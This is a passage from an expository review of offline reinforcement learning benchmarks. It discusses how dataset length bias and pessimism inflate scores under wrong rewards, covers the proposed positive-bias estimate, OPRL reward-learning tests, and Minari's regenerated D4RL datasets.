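The Meta-World results depend heavily on how researchers record the data. In these tasks a robot arm has to reach a goal. Li and colleagues changed the environment to end an episode on success, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps, so good runs are short. A successful run ends in a goal state that the learner can treat as lasting forever, whereas the data for a failed run stop at the time limit. Pessimistic algorithms therefore favour successful behaviour, and ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat cloning even with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues note that the original environment,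 where every episode lasts 500 steps, would not in general produce this bias.

The Meta-World tasks also differ widely in how much the reward matters. CQL closed a drawer 91% of the time with the true reward and between 96% and 99% of the time with the wrong ones. It opened a door 82% of the time with the true reward, 7% with zero rewards, 12% with random rewards and never with the negated reward. Only the door task tests the reward, and averaging over the two tasks would hide this.

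### Putting a number on the bias

Li and colleagues propose to estimate a dataset's positive bias as

J* / max(J* − J_worst, 0),

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest true return among policies trained on the zero, random and negated rewards. The estimate is 1 if the worst of these policies earns nothing, 2 if it earns half the best return, and infinite if it earns all of it. With ATAC, it was infinite for hopper-expert and walker2d-expert. Li, Misra and colleagues, in *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a web page about the paper, urge researchers to report the estimate for new offline benchmarks and to use it when they interpret new algorithms' results.

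The estimate depends on both the dataset and the algorithm. On walker2d-medium, ATAC's policies stayed upright for almost the whole episode with every wrong reward, while CQL's worst score was 1.2. Using normalised scores in place of returns and 100 as the best score, CQL's estimate is 100/(100 − 1.2) ≈ 1.01, or practically no bias.

The number also does not show whether a result comes from a survival instinct or simply from imitating decent data. By the same calculation, CQL scores 1.58 on hopper-medium and 1.75 on halfcheetah-medium, although only the Hopper data have a length bias.

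Shin and colleagues' percentage compares the true reward with the best trivial alternative, while Li and colleagues use the worst wrong reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, CQL scored 81.2 with all rewards set to zero, more than with the true reward, so by Shin and colleagues' measure the reward adds nothing. The negated reward cut the score to 42.4, so the reward clearly influences the policy. For a method that learns a reward, the comparison with zeros is more relevant, because a method that learned nothing would produce a reward closer to a constant than to the negated true reward.

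Some researchers use constant labels deliberately. Li and colleagues cite two methods for datasets in which some steps have no reward, one of them from *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Both give the unlabelled steps the lowest possible reward and then run offline RL. Because these labels don't have to be learned, this is a natural baseline for any method that learns a reward to fill in the missing labels.

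Pessimism can also make a good reward look bad. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, offline RL may not produce the right behaviour even with the right reward, and that relabelling the data will not easily fix this. Low scores in the relabelling protocol are therefore as hard to interpret as high ones.

The protocol also doesn't test the learned reward outside the data. On Atari, new agents exploited frozen rewards by reaching situations that the training data did not cover. A pessimistic agent avoids such situations. This is useful in practice, but it also allows two rewards to get the same score even if they differ completely outside the data.

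### Datasets on which the reward matters

Shin and colleagues built new tasks from data that were not collected for any particular goal. One uses recordings of a ball moving between random points in an open area. From the same recordings, OPRL learned to make the ball circle clockwise, circle counter-clockwise, stay near the top, or trace a "2" or a "Z", although no recording contains a full orbit. A zero reward would lead to the same policy whatever the user wanted, so it could not produce both clockwise and counter-clockwise circles.

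They measured the effect on a version of the pole-balancing task in which every episode lasts 200 steps, so the endings give no information about the goal. OPRL learned three different goals from 1,000 episodes of random control.

| Goal | Steps out of 200 in the random data | Steps out of 200 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pole upright | 23 | 111 |
| Spin the pole clockwise | 71 | 128 |
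| Spin the pole counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

In a small study, six people answered the questions instead of a program. For a goal in the medium maze, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. All six people taught the ball to orbit. In a maze with a region that the user wanted the ball to avoid, the policy learned from 25 chosen questions made a detour around that region. These are demanding tests of a learned reward, but for the orbits and the detour Shin and colleagues mostly show example paths rather than scores.

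Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, call D4RL the default benchmark for offline RL, but its datasets depend on versions of Gym and MuJoCo that nobody maintains. Minari is a library for sharing such datasets, and it stores the settings and software versions needed to regenerate each one. These records matter because a changed time limit or simulator version can make two scores incomparable without leaving any trace in the data.

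Younis and colleagues regenerated D4RL's maze, hand and kitchen datasets and recorded new ones for the running robots. They trained behavioural cloning and several offline RL algorithms on most of these datasets. The table gives average normalised scores for each group.

| Datasets | Behavioural cloning | Best offline RL algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95.4 | 96.1 |
| Walker2d | 85.0 | 86.1 |
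| HalfCheetah | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| Hand: ball | 36.1 | 36.2 |
| Hand: hammer | 53.9 | 57.5 |
| Hand: door | 36.9 | 41.6 |
| Hand: pen | 78.4 | 91.3 |
| Ant in a maze | 47.0 | 72.8 |
| Ball in a maze | 58.3 | 85.9 |

Cloning never uses the reward, so it works as a control. On the new Hopper data, the five algorithms that do use the reward scored within a point of cloning. Even a perfectly recovered reward could hardly improve on cloning there, so these datasets are no use for ranking methods that learn rewards. The mazes leave far more room for improvement, as they did in Shin and colleagues' control. But a gap between cloning and offline RL does not prove that the reward is responsible, because on the D4RL Hopper data pessimism alone was enough to beat cloning.

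These scores are optimistic because Younis and colleagues report the best policy each algorithm reached at any point in training, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. The scores also can't be compared with older ones, because the experts for the new running datasets get 1.34 times as much reward as D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times as much on Walker2d. A score of 100 therefore now means a faster robot.
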